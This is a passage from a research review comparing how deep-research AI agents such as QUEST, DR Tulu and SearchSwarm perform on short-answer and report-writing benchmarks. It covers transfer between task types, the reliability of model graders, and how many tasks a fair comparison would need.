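| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | 56.3 | 74.1 |

The agent trained on single answers did better on three of the four tests that ask for a single answer. QUEST-30B did better on both report tests, on WideSearch, and on Mind2Web 2, where an answer must meet a list of explicit conditions and cite its sources. Xie and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities depend on how its developers made the training data.

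The mixture may not be the only cause of QUEST's gains. Tongyi DeepResearch produced the trajectories for QUEST's fine-tuning, but GPT-5.2 polished the final reports, so QUEST could learn a better writing style than Tongyi DeepResearch's. QUEST's training also used the same four headings that DeepResearch Bench uses for grading, and the same kind of comparison against a reference, so part of its gain on that test may come from familiarity with the marking scheme. Its larger gain on LiveResearchBench, another set of 100 report tasks, is some reassurance that familiarity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

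Fine-tuning made QUEST-35B, the larger of Xie and colleagues' models, write worse reports than it did before training, even though about 19% of the fine-tuning trajectories were reports. It raised most of the model's scores on checkable tasks. One possible reason for the worse reports is that the teacher model's reports were weaker than those the student could already write. Reinforcement learning then improved the reports substantially, although only 269 of its 1,133 tasks were open-ended, but it slightly lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA.

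This experiment adds one training stage at a time, and the stages contain both kinds of task. It doesn't include a model trained only on checkable tasks, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning on short answers would have improved the reports too.

The size of the model also affects what carries over. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version on the same data, and it did well on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA but fell far behind the larger versions on both report tests. A small model trained on these trajectories can apparently learn to find facts without learning to combine them into a report.

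### Training on reports and testing on short answers

DR Tulu provides evidence that training also carries over in the other direction, with practice at writing reports helping a little with finding short answers. Ai2 reports that reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the fine-tuned model's average on four long-answer tests from 54.5 to 65.6, and its average on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 61.3. About 70% of the short-answer gain came from one test, where the score rose from 31.9 to 39.0.

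DR Tulu's training did not help with long lists of exact conditions. When Xie and colleagues ran DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2, it succeeded on 1.6% of the tasks, or about two of 120. Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained on questions with a single answer, succeeded on 16.7%. A report can earn partial credit for covering most of what a reader wants, while success on Mind2Web 2 requires meeting every condition. The difference in size between the agents may explain some of this tenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

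### New subjects and new kinds of task

DR Tulu 2 is the successor to DR Tulu, and its results are harder to use as evidence about reports. Chen and colleagues report that DR-Tulu2-4B averages 49.3 over ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the strongest earlier open agent. Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) gives the individual scores and lists only one of the ten, DeepResearch Bench II, as a rubric score. The model scored 41.3 on it and averaged 50.1 on the other nine, so the overall average is very weak evidence about report writing.

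The model gained between 5.7 and 28.2 points over its starting model on every benchmark, so it improved by at least 5.7 points on the rubric test, DeepResearch Bench II. Chen and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, with no trajectories from a stronger model, so the gain can't come from imitating another model's reports, as QUEST's might. But one of the three training environments involved synthesising scientific literature, so the model wasn't trained on simple fact-finding alone.

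Chen and colleagues trained the model on general web search first, then science, then finance. Its average score rose as they added environments, and some of the gains were on benchmarks outside those three subjects. On one of these, HSCodeComp, where the model must give the customs codes of products, it scored 41.8, at least 5.7 points more than before training. Ai2 reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task.

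These results show that search skills carry over from one subject to another, but they do not show that the skills carry over from short answers to reports. An agent that has practised on company filings may look up customs codes better simply because both tasks depend on finding the right page. To write a report, the agent also has to decide what to include and when it has read enough.

### Breadth, conflict and uncertainty

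Short-answer training could even make reports worse. On a question with one answer, an agent can stop searching once a candidate fits every clue, and if two sources disagree, it is rewarded for picking the correct one. A report on whether cities should charge drivers needs evidence from several cities. If two studies of London's traffic disagree, the report needs to say so, and may also need to explain why.

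SearchSwarm's training data could encourage such habits. Lan and colleagues say that an answer should express uncertainty when its evidence is incomplete or contradictory, but they kept only trajectories whose final answers were correct. These included trajectories in which the software made the agent answer immediately because it was close to the context limit, so the data can include lucky guesses.

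The comparison between QUEST-30B and Tongyi DeepResearch somewhat supports the worry about breadth. On WideSearch, which asks for many facts at once, the agent trained on single answers scored 17 points lower. But FORT-Searcher trained only on single-answer questions, and its WideSearch scores rose with all three starting models. SearchSwarm also gained 13.5 points on ResearchQA, which rewards coverage. An agent that gives up too early on one answer will probably also give up too early on a list, so learning to keep searching may help with both.

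Commercial agents have trouble with breadth too. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research tasks, gives separate scores for breadth and depth.

| Agent | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 29.3 | 43.4 |

All three did worse on breadth than on depth, but that doesn't show their training was the cause. Their developers haven't published the mix of training tasks, and the breadth criteria may be harder to meet.

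Conflict and uncertainty are harder to measure than breadth. An agent could improve its average rubric score by covering more points while becoming worse at reporting disagreement. An experimenter could use the method in *DeepStress* to plant two credible studies with opposite conclusions among the search results, then check whether the report mentions both. Running this test before and after short-answer training would show whether the training makes an agent more likely to ignore one of the studies.

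### Would removing shortcuts improve reports?

Deng and colleagues tested FORT-Searcher on short answers and on WideSearch's tables of facts, but not on reports. SearchSwarm, QUEST and DR Tulu 2 don't show whether the training carries over to reports, because none of them compares training questions that have more shortcuts with ones that have fewer.

SearchSwarm suggests that removing shortcuts isn't essential. Some of its training questions came from OpenSeeker, which had the highest answer-before-evidence rate in Deng and colleagues' comparison, but SearchSwarm's reports still improved. The citation rule may have compensated for the weak questions. An agent that already knows the answer still has to find pages to cite, so it gets some practice at gathering evidence. If so, shortcuts would do more harm to agents trained without such a rule.

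Training on better questions may help with open-ended research, because an agent that has learned to reword failed queries and follow evidence from page to page should find more material for a report. FORT's questions also require the agent to compare separate records, which reports often need. But the agent spends much of its effort on these questions identifying something that a real user would have named, and that skill may be of little use for a question about congestion charges.

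Deng and colleagues have already trained two agents that could be used to test this directly, both on 100-call trajectories, one with public questions and one with FORT's. Both agents could research the same report tasks. A single model should then write the reports from the sources each agent found, so that differences in style don't affect the result.

Such a test would need many tasks. FORT's advantage on BrowseComp was only 3.2 points, and the effect on reports is likely to be smaller. Suppose the true difference is one point, and the differences between the agents' scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of ten points. An 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 780 tasks. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, which would give the same chance only if the true difference were about 2.8 points or more.

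### How far to trust the graders

All these report scores come from models that apply rubrics. *DeepResearch Bench II* takes its criteria from reports by human experts, because scores based on model-defined criteria can be biased relative to expert judgement and are hard to verify. Lv and colleagues' results support this concern, since the report that experts preferred scored higher under GPT-5's rubrics in only about 61% of pairs.

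Different tests can also rank the same agents differently. Xie and colleagues ran or collected results for four open agents on two report tests.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| QUEST-30B | 45.3 | 74.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40.5 | 56.3 |
| OpenResearcher | 35.4 | 61.3 |

The QUEST agents score higher than Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher on both tests. But which QUEST agent does better depends on the test, as does whether Tongyi DeepResearch beats OpenResearcher. The tests contain different tasks and may reward different qualities, so both rankings could be right, but a five-point gap on one test isn't enough to show that one agent does better research.

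A grader's bias doesn't distort a comparison if it affects both agents equally. But training often changes the length, structure and number of citations of an agent's reports, which are the features most likely to influence a grader. Comparisons between a trained agent and its untrained starting model are therefore especially prone to this bias. Xie and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to train a model to prefer the better of two reports. The training was unstable and brought no improvement. They suspect that small differences in rubric scores often don't correspond to real differences in quality.

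The largest gains, such as SearchSwarm's 13.5 points on ResearchQA and QUEST-30B's lead of nearly 18 points on LiveResearchBench, are probably too big to be grading noise alone, but they could still reflect better presentation. Human experts could settle much of this by comparing pairs of reports without knowing which agent wrote them, and by checking a random sample of the important claims against their sources. Checking the claims matters more for research because, even when a report is clear, readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is true.

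### Reports and new findings

A high score on these tests would not show that an agent can discover anything, because a report brings together what other people have already found. Shi, Chen and colleagues classify proposing hypotheses and running experiments as part of a later phase than writing reports.

The scoring also limits these tests to existing knowledge. ResearchQA takes its criteria from survey articles and DeepResearch Bench II from expert reports, so an agent earns credit for recovering what those sources contain. A correct new idea would earn nothing unless a criterion allowed for it. Citation checks have the same effect, because no existing page supports a new result. Assessing a new finding requires repeating the analysis or running the experiment, which takes far longer than comparing a report with a rubric.
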